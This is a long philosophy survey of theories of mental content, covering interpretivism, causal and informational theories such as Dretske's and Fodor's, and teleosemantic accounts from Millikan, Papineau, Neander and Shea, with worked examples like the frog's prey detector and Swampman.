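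Block reports that Dennett answered by requiring an intelligent system to respond sensibly without searching an exponentially growing number of possibilities. Block rightly replies that this concedes the main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on how a system produces its behavior. In the real world, anything that talks as well as Aunt Bertha must have a compact and flexible inner organization, so behavior is excellent evidence of it. But if that organization is part of what makes somebody a thinker, then predictability alone is not enough. An interpretivist who wants to keep the original claim has to accept that the lookup table has beliefs.

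Christopher Peacocke's puppet is a similar case. A computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do, given any past history and current stimulation, so the body behaves just like a person. Peacocke thinks it has no beliefs. Byrne finds this debatable and suggests that the setting is misleading, because shrinking the computer and putting it in the body's skull should make no difference to whether the body has a mind.

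Byrne seems right that the distance to Mars is irrelevant. Without that detail, the puppet is a body that runs on a stored list of responses. This is very close to Block's robot, so the puppet adds little to the case against interpretivism. If Martians were instead choosing each movement as it happened, the body would be more like a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because somebody else is thinking of them.

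### The charge of circularity

To interpret somebody is to form beliefs about them. If Anna has beliefs only because Ben interprets her, then somebody must interpret Ben, and so on. The view that all content is derived faces the same regress.

One reply is that no actual interpreter is needed. On this view, Anna believes that the shop is open if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information *would* attribute that belief to her. Byrne compares this to the view that something is morally good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it to be good. The claim about belief might be true, but it can't explain what belief consists in, since the interpreter's judgments are themselves beliefs.

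Byrne also argues that the claim is false. Suppose you are walking alone through a forest and glimpse a rabbit in the grass. You think "a rabbit", show no sign of having seen it, and forget about it before you get home. You believed there was a rabbit, but an interpreter who watched everything you did would not know this. The interpreter would have to know what you would have done in other circumstances, such as mentioning the rabbit if you had met a rabbit hunter just afterwards. Neither ordinary people nor anthropologists start with such knowledge.

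A better reply does without the interpreter. Dennett holds that a pattern exists if the data can be described efficiently, even if nobody ever finds the description. He also thinks that talk of belief measures a person's dispositions, so the pattern can include what you would have said to the hunter. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, likewise holds that to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it, and denies that this requires your beliefs to be discoverable.

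This removes the regress but doesn't explain what makes an interpretation apt. In *Interpretivism and norms*, Curry (2020) argues that people follow many different norms when they attribute beliefs, and that interpretivists must therefore either give up the idea that norms are part of what belief is or accept that different norms constitute belief in different contexts.

Charity and rationality are also defined in terms of truth and what follows from what, so a theory that relies on them is not naturalistic. The charge of circularity is therefore fair if interpretivism is meant to reduce content to something else, but not if it is only a claim about which things have beliefs and how definite those beliefs are.

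### What interpretivism grants to realism

If nobody had ever interpreted Anna, the pattern in her behavior would still have been there, and on Dennett's account she would still have believed that the shop was open. In this sense, he grants that the content of her belief doesn't depend on an interpreter. He keeps a weaker link to interpreters, since he holds that an observer must be able in principle to recognize the pattern. He also grants that interpretations can be wrong. If you took Anna to believe that the shop was a planet, you would predict almost nothing she did.

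Dennett denies that there must be anything more definite behind the pattern. Jerry Fodor expected to find a structure in the brain for each belief, with parts that correspond to the parts of a sentence. In 1981 Dennett thought some version of this would probably turn out to be correct, but he insisted that people would have beliefs even if it didn't. For him, a brain state represents something only because of its role in guiding a creature to which the intentional stance already applies. The content of Anna's brain states therefore depends on what Anna as a whole believes and wants, not the other way round.

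He also denies that every question about what somebody believes has an answer. When two interpretations are equally good, there may be no fact about which is correct, though it is an objective fact that they are equally good. A realist who thinks there must be a truth about what Ella intended has to base it on something other than how well an interpretation predicts her behavior, such as what caused her brain states or what they evolved to do.

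## Can causes or information settle what a state represents?

A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because Judy stood in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to introduce an idea that Dennis Stampe developed in 1977, that what something represents depends on what causes it.

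The simplest version is the crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. More exactly, a type of brain state represents horses if there is a law that horses cause states of that type. The law can have exceptions, since it only has to hold other things being equal, as laws in geology do.

### A cow on a dark night

Suppose a type of state in Anna's brain, H, occurs when she sees a horse. One dark night she walks past a cow, and the cow causes H. We would normally say that she has mistaken the cow for a horse. But according to the crude theory, H represents whatever causes it, and cows on dark nights cause it, so H means *horse or cow on a dark night*. The theory therefore implies that she has made no mistake.

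By the same reasoning, every other mistake also counts as correct, since whatever fools Anna becomes part of what H means. This is called the disjunction problem because the theory makes H's content a set of alternatives joined by "or". Its best-known statement is in Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984). Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* quotes Dretske's reason for taking such problems seriously: only a system that can get things wrong has anything approaching meaning when it gets things right.

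Excluding mistakes would not be enough to solve the problem. Thinking about saddles may also cause H, even though Anna has not mistaken a saddle for a horse. Boghossian points out in *Naturalizing Content* that one thought often causes another in this way without any error. A causal theory therefore has to specify, in naturalistic terms, which of H's many causes determine its content.

### Information as certainty

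In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske started from information instead of causes. Brandl, in *Intentionality, Information, and Experience*, quotes the definition. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

Here *k* is what the receiver already knows. Suppose you know that Anna is either at home or at the shop. Seeing that she isn't at the shop then carries the information that she is at home. It wouldn't carry that information for somebody who thought she might be at work. The second condition excludes anything the receiver already knew.

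Knowledge has content, so a theory that explains all content must eventually do without *k*. For a simple detector, we can replace *k* with background facts, such as how common different things are in the detector's surroundings.

The demand for certainty means that a signal can't carry false information, and that ordinary instruments carry less information than people think. If an alcohol thermometer has a small hole in the glass, its column may stand at the ten-degree mark when the temperature is twelve degrees. Ryder points out that the column's height therefore guarantees only a long disjunction: either the glass is intact and it is ten degrees, or there is a hole of a certain size and it is slightly warmer, and so on. Vision can go wrong in many more ways than a thermometer can, so the disjunction for a visual state would be even longer.

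### An alarm that is usually wrong

Suppose an animal has a brain state that works as an alarm. Predators are present 1% of the time. The alarm fires on 90% of the occasions when a predator is present and on 5% of the others. Over 10,000 occasions, we would expect these results:

| | Alarm fires | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No predator | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
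| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

A predator is present during 90 of the 585 firings, so each firing raises the probability of a predator from 1% to about 15.4%. In bits, this increase is log₂ (0.154 / 0.01), or about 3.9.

Dretske's definition requires certainty, so the alarm doesn't carry the information that a predator is present, which is only 15% likely when it fires. It does carry the information that something that triggers it is present, because the probability of that rises from about 6% to certainty when the alarm fires. But if this is what the alarm represents, it is never wrong.

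The alarm still seems to be about predators. An animal that runs whenever the alarm fires will usually waste its effort, but it will be warned of nine predators out of ten. One response is to require something weaker than certainty.

One proposal is that a state represents whatever is most probable when the state occurs. But 85% of the alarm's firings happen when there is no predator, so the alarm would be more likely to represent something harmless. The proposal also favors disjunctions, because *predator or waving branch* can never be less probable than *predator*. Setting a probability threshold doesn't help much. Ryder notes that how often a judgment is correct depends on what it is about, because temperature is easier to judge than anger. We would therefore have to know a state's content before we could set the right threshold for it.

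Another proposal reverses the probabilities, so that a state represents whatever is most likely to trigger it. This works better, since predators trigger the alarm 90% of the time. If waving branches trigger it half the time, they may cause more false alarms than predators cause true ones, because branches are more common, but the alarm will still represent predators. It won't represent the disjunction *predator or waving branch* either, because the disjunction's rate is an average of the two and therefore lower than the rate for predators.

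Robert Rupert's best test theory applies to symbols for natural kinds, such as biological species and chemical substances. Roughly, a child's symbol means *pig* if pigs are more effective at triggering it than any other natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a child who has seen few pigs may think of a pig more reliably on hearing a question such as "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on meeting a pig. If questions are a natural kind, the symbol would then mean the question on this theory.

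A more general difficulty arises if predators trigger the alarm only by casting a looming shape on the animal's retina. If 90% of predators cast the shape and the shape always triggers the alarm, the shape triggers it more reliably than predators do. Even if the shape sometimes failed to trigger it, predators could not do better, since they work only through the shape. So the alarm would represent a shape on the retina. Rupert can reply that retinal shapes are not a natural kind. But predators may not be one either, if they include both hawks and foxes, so the reply doesn't help with the alarm.

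### When does learning stop?

We could also keep the requirement of certainty but apply it only under good conditions. In daylight, perhaps only horses cause H. But the right conditions vary with the content. In Ryder's example, people need good light to recognize a tuba and darkness to recognize a star. So we would again have to know what a state represents before we could say which conditions are right. And even if only horses cause H in daylight, we would still need a reason to think that H means *horse* rather than *horse in daylight*, and that it means the same thing at night.

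Dretske proposed in 1981 to look at how the state acquired its content. While Anna is learning what horses are, a teacher makes sure she sees real horses in good light and corrects her errors. During this period, H comes to carry the information that a horse is present. H's content is fixed once the training ends, so if a cow later causes H, Anna has made a mistake.

Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the learning period. Children use words correctly and incorrectly for years, and adults go on learning too. Saying that the learning ends when Anna knows what H means would assume what the theory has to explain.

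Fodor's other objection is more serious. Suppose that no cow appeared on a dark night while Anna was learning. If one had, it would have caused H. So her training is equally consistent with her having learned to detect only horses and with her having learned to detect cows on dark nights too. The teacher meant her to learn about horses, but that intention itself has content, so a naturalistic theory can't appeal to it.

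One could better reply that the teacher would have corrected her about the cow, which appeals to what happens after a mistake and not just to what caused the state. But if the correction depends on the teacher's recognizing horses, we have to explain the content of the teacher's states as well. The proposal also doesn't cover unlearned states, such as an alarm that an animal has from birth. Dretske later appealed to the functions that states acquire through learning or evolution.

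### Which causes depend on which

Fodor's own solution was to look at how a state's causes are related to one another. Cows cause H on dark nights only because they look like horses and horses cause H. But horses would cause H even if no cow ever did. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. On this theory, H means *horse* if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that horses cause H.
2. If anything else causes H, that law depends on the law that horses cause H, but not the other way around.
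3. The dependence holds at a single time, so breaking the law about horses would immediately break the others.

If horses stopped causing H, cows on dark nights would stop causing it too. If somebody lit the field so that Anna could see the cows properly, cows would stop causing H, but horses would still cause it. On this theory, H therefore means *horse*, and Anna is wrong when a cow causes it. Thoughts about saddles also cause H only because horses do, so they are not part of its content either. The theory doesn't need a teacher or ideal conditions.

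The third condition excludes cases in which one cause depends on another only historically. A bell can make a trained dog salivate because food did so first, but this doesn't mean the dog's saliva represents food.

In *A Theory of Reference*, Hilary Putnam doubts that the dependence always runs in one direction. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to use the word "soldier". If these impostors stopped having this effect, the word's meaning would most likely have changed, and then real soldiers would no longer cause people to use it either. Fodor could instead imagine that people had become able to recognize every impostor, but Putnam thinks this is much further from reality.

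### What makes the dependence asymmetric?

Fodor also has to explain why cows could cause H only because horses do. H is an event in the brain, and many things could cause such an event. He can't give the obvious answer, that H means *horse* and Anna takes the cow for a horse, because the dependence has to explain what H means.

Fodor tried to show that we can judge which possible situations are closer to ours without appealing to meaning. His argument concerns the word "water" and XYZ, an imaginary liquid that people can't tell apart from H₂O. To imagine people who can tell the liquids apart and call only H₂O "water", we would have to change the liquids or people's senses. To imagine them calling only XYZ "water", we would also have to change their intention to use the word for the same kind of stuff as their local samples. Fodor concluded that the H₂O situation is closer to ours because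 it requires one less change.

Boghossian replies that one of the liquids may be much easier to detect. A tiny change to our noses might make XYZ smell foul, while we could learn to recognize H₂O only after large changes to our bodies and surroundings. The XYZ situation might then be physically closer to our actual one. Fodor could give the change of intention more weight, but an intention has content, so his theory would no longer be naturalistic. I think this objection succeeds against Fodor's argument, though something else could still explain the asymmetry.

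A more promising explanation is that a cow in the dark causes H because it produces the same kind of image on Anna's retina as a horse does. This explains the dependence without mentioning meaning, but it suggests that the image is more fundamental than the horse.

### Horses and retinal images

Suppose horses cause H only by producing one kind of retinal image. If the image stopped causing H, horses would stop causing H too. But if horses came to look different and no longer produced the image, the image would still cause H. The law about horses therefore depends on the law about the image, and not the other way around. So by Fodor's conditions, H means the retinal image rather than horses. Philosophers call this the problem of intermediate causes, or the distality problem.

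Fodor replied that no single kind of image plays this role. Anna might think of a horse because she sees a hoofprint, hears a whinny, or reads a note in any language she understands. Given the right background beliefs, almost any stimulation of her senses could make her think a horse is nearby. Fodor argued that such an open-ended list of stimulations cannot feature in a law.

This reply is reasonable for beliefs, but it doesn't work for a simple perceptual state that only a few fixed patterns can trigger. Ryder suggests that Fodor might accept that such states represent patterns of stimulation. That would be a serious drawback, because it would mean that the animal's alarm was about its own retina and not about predators.

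The reply creates a problem even for beliefs. If background beliefs allow almost any stimulation to cause H, they also allow almost anything other than a horse to cause it. In Boghossian's example, somebody sees an Australian bird called a currawong and thinks it is a magpie, because the Pope said so and they believe everything he says. Boghossian argues that Fodor's theory requires a possible situation in which only magpies could cause the thought of a magpie. To describe that situation, we would have to exclude every belief that could lead somebody to make this mistake. There is no limit to these beliefs, and we can't identify them without saying what they are about.

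A different problem is that a surgeon could presumably produce H by stimulating Anna's brain with electrodes, even if horses had never caused H. The second condition would then fail. Fodor pointed out that the theory gives only sufficient conditions for a state to have a certain content, so it doesn't apply to H in that case. But if electrodes can produce almost any brain state, the theory may apply to almost none of them.

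### Plus and quus

These theories all base what a state means on how a person responds, or would respond, in various circumstances. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raises a problem for this approach that doesn't involve perception.

Suppose Ben has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Somebody asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. Kripke defines another function, quus, as follows:

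*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57; otherwise *x* quus *y* = 5

All of Ben's earlier answers fit both plus and quus. If he meant quus by "+", the correct answer is 5. Kripke asks what fact about Ben makes it true that he meant plus.

Ben's dispositions don't seem to settle what he means, even if he was disposed to answer 125 all along. People's dispositions are finite, and some numbers are so large that Ben would die before he finished reading them. He is also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose he often forgets to carry, so that he answers 115. If his dispositions settle what he means, then he has correctly calculated some other function that gives 115 for these numbers, rather than added incorrectly. In the same way, the crude causal theory implies that Anna correctly identified a horse or cow on a dark night.

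We could ask instead what Ben would say if he had unlimited memory and never made a slip. But a slip is a departure from the function he means, so this assumes we already know which function that is. Fodor appeals to a dependence among dispositions rather than to ideal conditions, but he still has to explain why the correct dispositions are more fundamental.

The skeptic in Kripke's book concludes that no fact about Ben makes it true that he meant plus. The argument about dispositions supports only the conclusion that dispositions alone do not settle what he meant. One reply is that addition is a more natural function than quus, just as Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others. Another is that Ben adds column by column, and nothing in this method treats numbers above 56 differently. The second reply seems promising to me, but it works only if something makes forgetting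 to carry a failure to follow Ben's method rather than part of the method.

### What information can contribute

Information still explains why the animal does well to run when its alarm fires. A predator is then fifteen times as likely as usual, and if the firings were unrelated to predators, running would waste energy. Information also limits what the alarm could plausibly represent, since its firing is evidence of predators but not of, say, the day of the week.

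The probabilities don't depend on anyone's interpretation, but they do depend on the animal's surroundings. If predators were present 10% of the time and the alarm worked the same way, two thirds of its firings would coincide with a predator. So the same state in two animals with identical brains could carry different amounts of information about predators. Content based on information would be interpreter-independent but not internally fixed.

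However, each firing carries information about too many things. It raises the probability of a predator, but also of a looming shape on the retina and a moving object nearby. We also can't tell from the probabilities which firings are mistakes. The 495 firings without a predator are false alarms only if the alarm represents predators.

For this reason, most theorists who start from information now add something to it, usually a function. Ryder's thermometer shows the appeal of this. The height of the liquid could result from many combinations of temperature and holes in the glass, but the thermometer's job is to indicate temperature, so the reading is wrong when the glass leaks. People gave the thermometer that job, but if the animal's alarm has the job of warning about predators, something other than people's intentions must have given it that job.

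## Can biological function settle what a state represents?

On the selected-effect theory, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of that kind did that led selection to favor them. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Ancestral hearts helped animals survive by pumping, which is part of why animals have hearts today. The noise was a by-product of pumping and did not affect their survival.

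Functions of this sort set a standard that a part can fail to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a pineal gland that is too damaged to secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, because that depends on what earlier glands did, not on what this one can do. Failure can even be the usual outcome, as with sperm, few of which fertilize an egg even though that is their function. The standard is purely descriptive and doesn't imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

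Teleosemantics uses this standard to explain misrepresentation. If selection gave an animal's alarm the function of warning about predators, the alarm can be wrong even though nobody intended it to mean anything. Teleosemanticists disagree about which function determines the content, and the standard test case is a frog catching its prey.

### What the frog snaps at

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves past it. Its visual system enters a certain state, and that state sets off the tongue. In the wild, most small dark things that move past a frog are flies or other edible insects, so the state might mean *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*. Which snaps are mistakes depends on which of these it means:

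| What the frog snaps at | If the state means *fly* | If it means *food* | If it means *small dark moving thing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small edible beetle | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| A black pellet rolling past | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

The case in the last row really happens. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that frogs with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, try to catch hands and even their own limbs. So all three contents allow for error, and we need another reason to choose among them.

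### Millikan and the needs of the tongue

Millikan looks at how the frog uses the state. On her theory, a representation stands between a producer, here the visual system, and a consumer, here the mechanisms that control the tongue. Selection shaped the two to work together, and it favored earlier consumers because they fed frogs. For Millikan, the state's content is what it had to correspond to on those occasions for the tongue to feed the frog in the usual way. There had to be food in front of the frog, which could be a beetle as well as a fly but not a pellet, so the state means that there is food here now.

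Representations also belong to systems. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees then fly in a direction and for a distance that match the dance. In Shea's illustration, two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 meters away in the direction of the sun. A single rule connects each dance with a place, and the foraging bees succeed in the usual way only when there is nectar at that place.

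This theory handles two problems that simpler ones could not. A state can mean *predator* even if most of its occurrences are false alarms, as long as it was right often enough to benefit the animals that used it. The theory also seems to explain why the frog's state is about something out in the world, since a pattern of light on the retina does not nourish the frog. But the frog also needs that pattern to catch food, so it is not obvious that the conditions for success include the food and exclude the light.

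The conditions the consumer needs may also include too much. The tongue would not have fed the frog without oxygen and gravity. Millikan's defenders reply that these are present whether or not the state occurs, so they are not part of what this particular state has to match. A harder case is an infected fly, or a fly with a crow standing next to it. Snapping at these did not help ancestral frogs, so the state might seem to mean *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Millikan answers that the frog's visual system could have the job of producing states that match this condition only if it received signals that carried information about it, and it receives none. This is plausible, but it means that content depends on what the producer can detect as well as on what the consumer needs.

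Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu raises a different worry. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that the state therefore means something like *fewer snorf this way*. Pietroski objects that if you planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them, and that a kimu might never have seen a snorf and might be unable to recognize one.

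Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. But avoiding predators seems to explain why the mutation spread, not why a particular kimu walks towards the flag. If the state means *red*, it explains both the climb and the walk.

### Papineau and the fridge

In David Papineau's theory, a desire's content is the effect that led selection or learning to favor it. A desire for food has the function of getting the creature fed, so its content is that the creature gets food. Papineau then defines a belief's content as the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it works with. Suppose your desire for food combines with a belief and sends you to the fridge. Going there will satisfy the desire if there is food in the fridge, so that is what you believe.

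People also want things that nobody has wanted before, such as to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. This desire has no history of selection. Other desires, such as wanting tomorrow to be sunny, can't help bring about what the person wants. Papineau can reply that once some basic desires and beliefs have content, the concepts in them do too, and people can recombine those concepts in new ways. He would still have to explain which beliefs and desires are basic.

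The guarantee is also too strong. You reach the food only if you are right about where the fridge is and if gravity works as usual. Papineau deals with the first problem by applying his rule to whole sets of beliefs and comparing sets that share a member. That doesn't help with gravity, because you may have no belief about it.

In his earlier work, Papineau doubted that creatures without beliefs and desires have states with determinate content. On that view, there may be no fact about what the frog's state means. In 2016 he proposed a more general rule for simpler creatures, that a state represents whatever condition ensures that the behavior it prompts will fulfill the specific function of its system. If the specific function of the frog's prey-catching system is to obtain food, the state means *food*, as Millikan says.

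### Dretske and the peanut

Dretske's later theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), relies on what an individual animal learns. Suppose a light comes on whenever there is a peanut on the right. The animal sees the light, happens to reach right, gets the peanut, and becomes more likely to reach right the next time the light comes on. The light produces an inner state that indicates a peanut on the right, and learning connects this state to the reaching movement because of what it indicates. The state then has the function of indicating a peanut on the right, so its content is that there is a peanut on the right.

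Dretske's earlier theory needed a teacher to correct the learner's mistakes, which meant that someone else's states already had content. In this theory, the peanut corrects the mistakes instead. The theory also gives content a role in explaining behavior. Electrical and chemical events in the brain explain why the animal's arm moves now, but what the state indicated during learning explains why those events make the animal reach to the right rather than move in some other way.

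Dretske still required strict indication. If the light had come on even once without a peanut while the animal was learning, it would not have indicated a peanut, and learning could not have selected it for doing so. Fodor doubted that real learning ever meets this condition. Millikan's version is more realistic because it requires only that the state was right often enough to be useful.

Frogs don't have to learn to snap at small dark things, so on Dretske's theory the frog's state lacks the kind of content that explains behavior. Evolution may still have given the state the function of indicating something, but it is hard to say what, as Dretske had already recognized in 1986. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them makes them swim up and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets'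 function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have indicated it correctly.

Fred Dretske proposed in 1986 that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways of detecting it, because then no fixed list of nearer signals could be what the state has the function of detecting. Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete when the creature dies, since learning stops then. The requirement would also rule out misrepresentation by any perceptual system that works from birth.

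### Neander and the toad's midbrain

Karen Neander starts from what the visual system has the function of responding to. On her theory, a perceptual state means that something of kind C is present if the system that produces the state has the function of producing it in response to things of kind C because they are C. Some philosophers had argued that a system can't have the function of responding to something, because a function is an effect and a state's causes are not among its effects. Neander answers that selection can favor a system for being caused by one thing to do another. For example, many animals benefit from producing melatonin when the light dims, and would not benefit from producing it when the light brightens or at random.

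A frog's visual system responds to how things look and move, not to whether they are nutritious, so selection can't have favored it for detecting nutritious things. The state therefore means roughly *small dark moving thing*. The nutritional value of flies explains why this response spread, but it is not part of the content. For the same reason, the kimu's state means *red*.

Neander supports this with research on toads, which catch prey in much the same way. In experiments by Jörg-Peter Ewert and colleagues, toads turned towards a small strip moving lengthwise, as a worm does, but mostly ignored the same strip when it moved sideways. Certain cells in the optic tectum, a midbrain region that receives signals from the eyes, respond most strongly to much the same combinations of shape and movement. Neander argues that content should help explain how the toad's brain processes visual information,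 and that *toad food* is the wrong sort of content for this. Vision scientists generally hold that the brain represents the visible features of things before it represents features that can't be seen.

The experiments show what causes the cells to fire. Millikan can accept these results because she distinguishes what causes a state from what it represents. The evidence supports Neander's view only if we also accept her claim about what content should explain. That claim is reasonable for vision science, but a biologist explaining why toads have such cells will have to mention food.

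Neander also has to explain why the state isn't about light. Her answer is that the toad has the function of responding to prey-like objects *by* responding to the light they reflect, and does not have the function of responding to the light by responding to the objects. Martínez, in a review of her book *A Mark of the Mental*, argues that this makes it harder to exclude *bug*. One could just as well say that toads respond to bugs by responding to how bugs look, and the scientists whose 1959 study of frogs inspired the philosophers' example described what they had found as a system for detecting bugs. Neander could insist on counting only what the toad's cells can actually discriminate. But then the light has the better claim. If bugs (*B*) affect the cells (*T*) only through light (*L*), a theorem of information theory says that

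I(*T*; *L*) ≥ I(*T*; *B*)

The cells carry at least as much information about the light as about the bugs. Neander applies her rule about "by" only to candidates that pass her first test, so the result depends on whether that test excludes bugs. Martínez doubts that causation is definite enough for the test to exclude them.

### Which part of the history counts?

Fodor thought that all these theories fail for the same reason. Suppose that, where frogs evolved, flies were the only small dark moving things. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things. Fodor concluded that we can describe the function of the frog's detector either way, and that if content depends on which description we choose, the theories have not explained it in naturalistic terms.

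The usual reply is that two features can always occur together even though only one of them makes a difference to survival. Every heart that pumped also thumped, but selection favored hearts because they pumped. Fodor replied that we can think of a figure as having three angles without thinking of it as having three sides, and no history of selection could separate these features, since no figure has one without the other. But if the two features have exactly the same effects, they may be a single property that we can think about in two ways, using either the concept of an angle or the concept of a side.

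Neander's answer to a similar puzzle, about the property "grue", also bears on Kripke's example of plus and quus. Something is grue if somebody observes it before 2040 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Everything green that our ancestors saw was therefore also grue. Neander replies that a visual system that responded to grue would have to change how it responds in 2040, and ours has no mechanism for tracking the date.

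Neander herself raised a more serious problem, which the reply about hearts doesn't solve. Suppose selection favors a gene in antelopes that changes the shape of their hemoglobin. The antelopes take up more oxygen, so they can graze on higher ground, where the pasture is richer, and they have more offspring. The change caused all of these benefits, whereas thumping only accompanies pumping, and each benefit is part of why the gene spread. Similarly, the frog's detector responds to small dark moving things, which gets flies into the frog's mouth, which nourishes it, and selection favored the detector for that whole sequence.

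Millikan and Neander each have a rule that picks out one link in the causal chain. Nicholas Agar instead includes every property that mattered, so he thinks the frog's state means *small dark moving food*. Martínez proposed in 2013 that it represents the natural kind that explains why these properties go together, which would be something like *fly*. Each rule can give a definite answer, but the answers differ even though the theorists agree about the history. The history alone therefore doesn't settle the content, and each theorist needs a further reason for preferring one rule.

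One could also accept that the frog's state has no single exact content. Karl Bergman argues that this is more like ordinary vagueness than the radical indeterminacy Quine described, and that it gives us no reason to expect the same of human beliefs. The candidate contents all concern the same thing in front of the frog, and nobody thinks the state might mean *rain*. This view seems reasonable for frogs. It would be much harder to accept for people, who can think about food without thinking about small dark things, and a theory would have to explain how they do it.

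### Thoughts about quarks

People also think about quarks and democracy, which played no specific part in our ancestors' survival. Most teleosemantic theories therefore allow functions to come from learning as well as evolution. Millikan adds that new things can get functions from the mechanisms that produce them. To match a patch of seabed that none of its ancestors saw, an octopus may produce a pattern that no octopus has produced before. The pattern's function is to hide the octopus there, because the mechanism that produced it is for hiding octopuses.

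Similarly, if babies have an evolved mechanism for recognizing individual faces, one baby's mechanism can acquire the function of recognizing that baby's father. Shea thinks a mechanism can acquire a new function this way only if its evolved function is fairly specific. Suppose you learn the song of a loon, a water bird, through a general ability to find patterns in sounds. The evolved function of that ability doesn't determine whether your new state represents loons, one particular loon or just the sound. This problem isn't peculiar to teleosemantics, since nobody has yet explained in detail how any naturalistic theory would account for thoughts about democracy.

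### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and talks about philosophy, and Davidson's friends notice nothing odd. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the selected-effect theory none of his parts has a function. On standard teleosemantic theories, he therefore has no beliefs, and when he utters "It is raining", his words are neither true nor false.

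Many people find this absurd. One reply is to accept the conclusion and explain why it seems absurd. Everything we normally meet that is as intricate as an eye got that way through selection or design, so we attribute functions to intricate things out of habit. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that produces a replica of his old Tercel, except that the needle of its "gas gauge" doesn't move when the amount of gas changes. Nobody designed the gauge to measure anything, so it hasn't failed to do anything it was supposed to do, even though we might want to say it is broken.

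This works well for gauges but less well for minds. Suppose Swampman has the same conscious experiences as Davidson, as many philosophers would expect of an exact duplicate. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something red is there, and that is already a state with content. Dretske replied that conscious experience depends on history too. Neander and Papineau deny that an experience must have genuine content. Both replies have drawbacks, and neither follows from the theory of functions.

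Another reply is that a theory of what content really is need not match our intuitions about Swampman. In 1700 people might have called any clear, drinkable liquid "water", but water turned out to be H₂O, and a liquid with a different composition would not have been water, however closely it resembled water. Millikan and Neander argue that content might likewise turn out to depend on a certain kind of history, in which case Swampman would lack it. Biology already has categories that depend on history, such as offspring and species.

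In his version of this reply, Papineau concedes that Swampman might have beliefs, but says that teleosemantics is a claim about what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that if a being could have beliefs without any history of selection, then having beliefs doesn't consist in having such a history. This objection seems right if teleosemantics is meant as an account of what content is. Millikan and Neander's version avoids the objection, but their comparison with water shows only that our intuitions could be mistaken. To show that they are mistaken, one needs an independent reason to think that history helps explain what people and animals do.

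Some philosophers avoid the problem by defining function in a way that depends less on the past. Bence Nanay proposes that a part has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, which could be true of Swampman's heart as soon as Swampman exists. Critics have attacked this theory of function heavily, and not only for what it implies about content.

### Shea on what history explains

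For Shea, content serves to explain why creatures succeed or fail. When Swampman first appears, he has not succeeded or failed at anything, and it is unclear what would count as success for him, so his states have no content and there is nothing for content to explain. This changes as soon as he starts to get food and learn from feedback. He doesn't need millions of years of evolution, and Shea takes this to show that standard teleosemantics has no good account of why content should depend on them. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that Shea's view would also allow states of artificial systems to acquire content.

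*Representation in Cognitive Science* builds a theory on this idea. A system has what Shea calls a task function when it produces an outcome that meets two conditions:

- **The outcome is robust.** The system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify. If it also closes them when the light changes, it just about does.
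- **Something has stabilized the outcome.** Earlier outcomes of that kind led to natural selection for producing them, or to learning through feedback, or helped the organism itself to survive. Shea also allows deliberate design to play this role.

The system must also achieve the outcome by using inner states whose relations to the world it can exploit. One such relation is correlation. An animal's alarm correlates with shapes on its retina as well as with predators, but its correlation with predators more directly explains how running away has kept such animals alive. Another is structural correspondence, in which relations among inner states mirror relations among things in the world, as on a map.

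Unlike Millikan, Shea doesn't need to identify a consumer for each representation. Connections in the brain run forwards, backwards and sideways, and there is often no separate part that takes in a representation and turns it into behavior. But the two theories are otherwise similar, so Shea may also have to explain why the frog's state doesn't mean *uninfected food with no crow nearby*.

### When content adds something

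We could in principle explain everything an animal does without mentioning content, by describing how its surroundings affect its senses, how its inner states affect one another, and how its movements affect its surroundings. Shea accepts this, and requires content to provide a better explanation than this causal description does. Sometimes it adds nothing, as when we say that the firing pin of a rifle represents that somebody has pulled the trigger, when we already know the chain of causes between the finger and the bullet. Shea says the same about the bacteria with magnets, which on his theory represent nothing.

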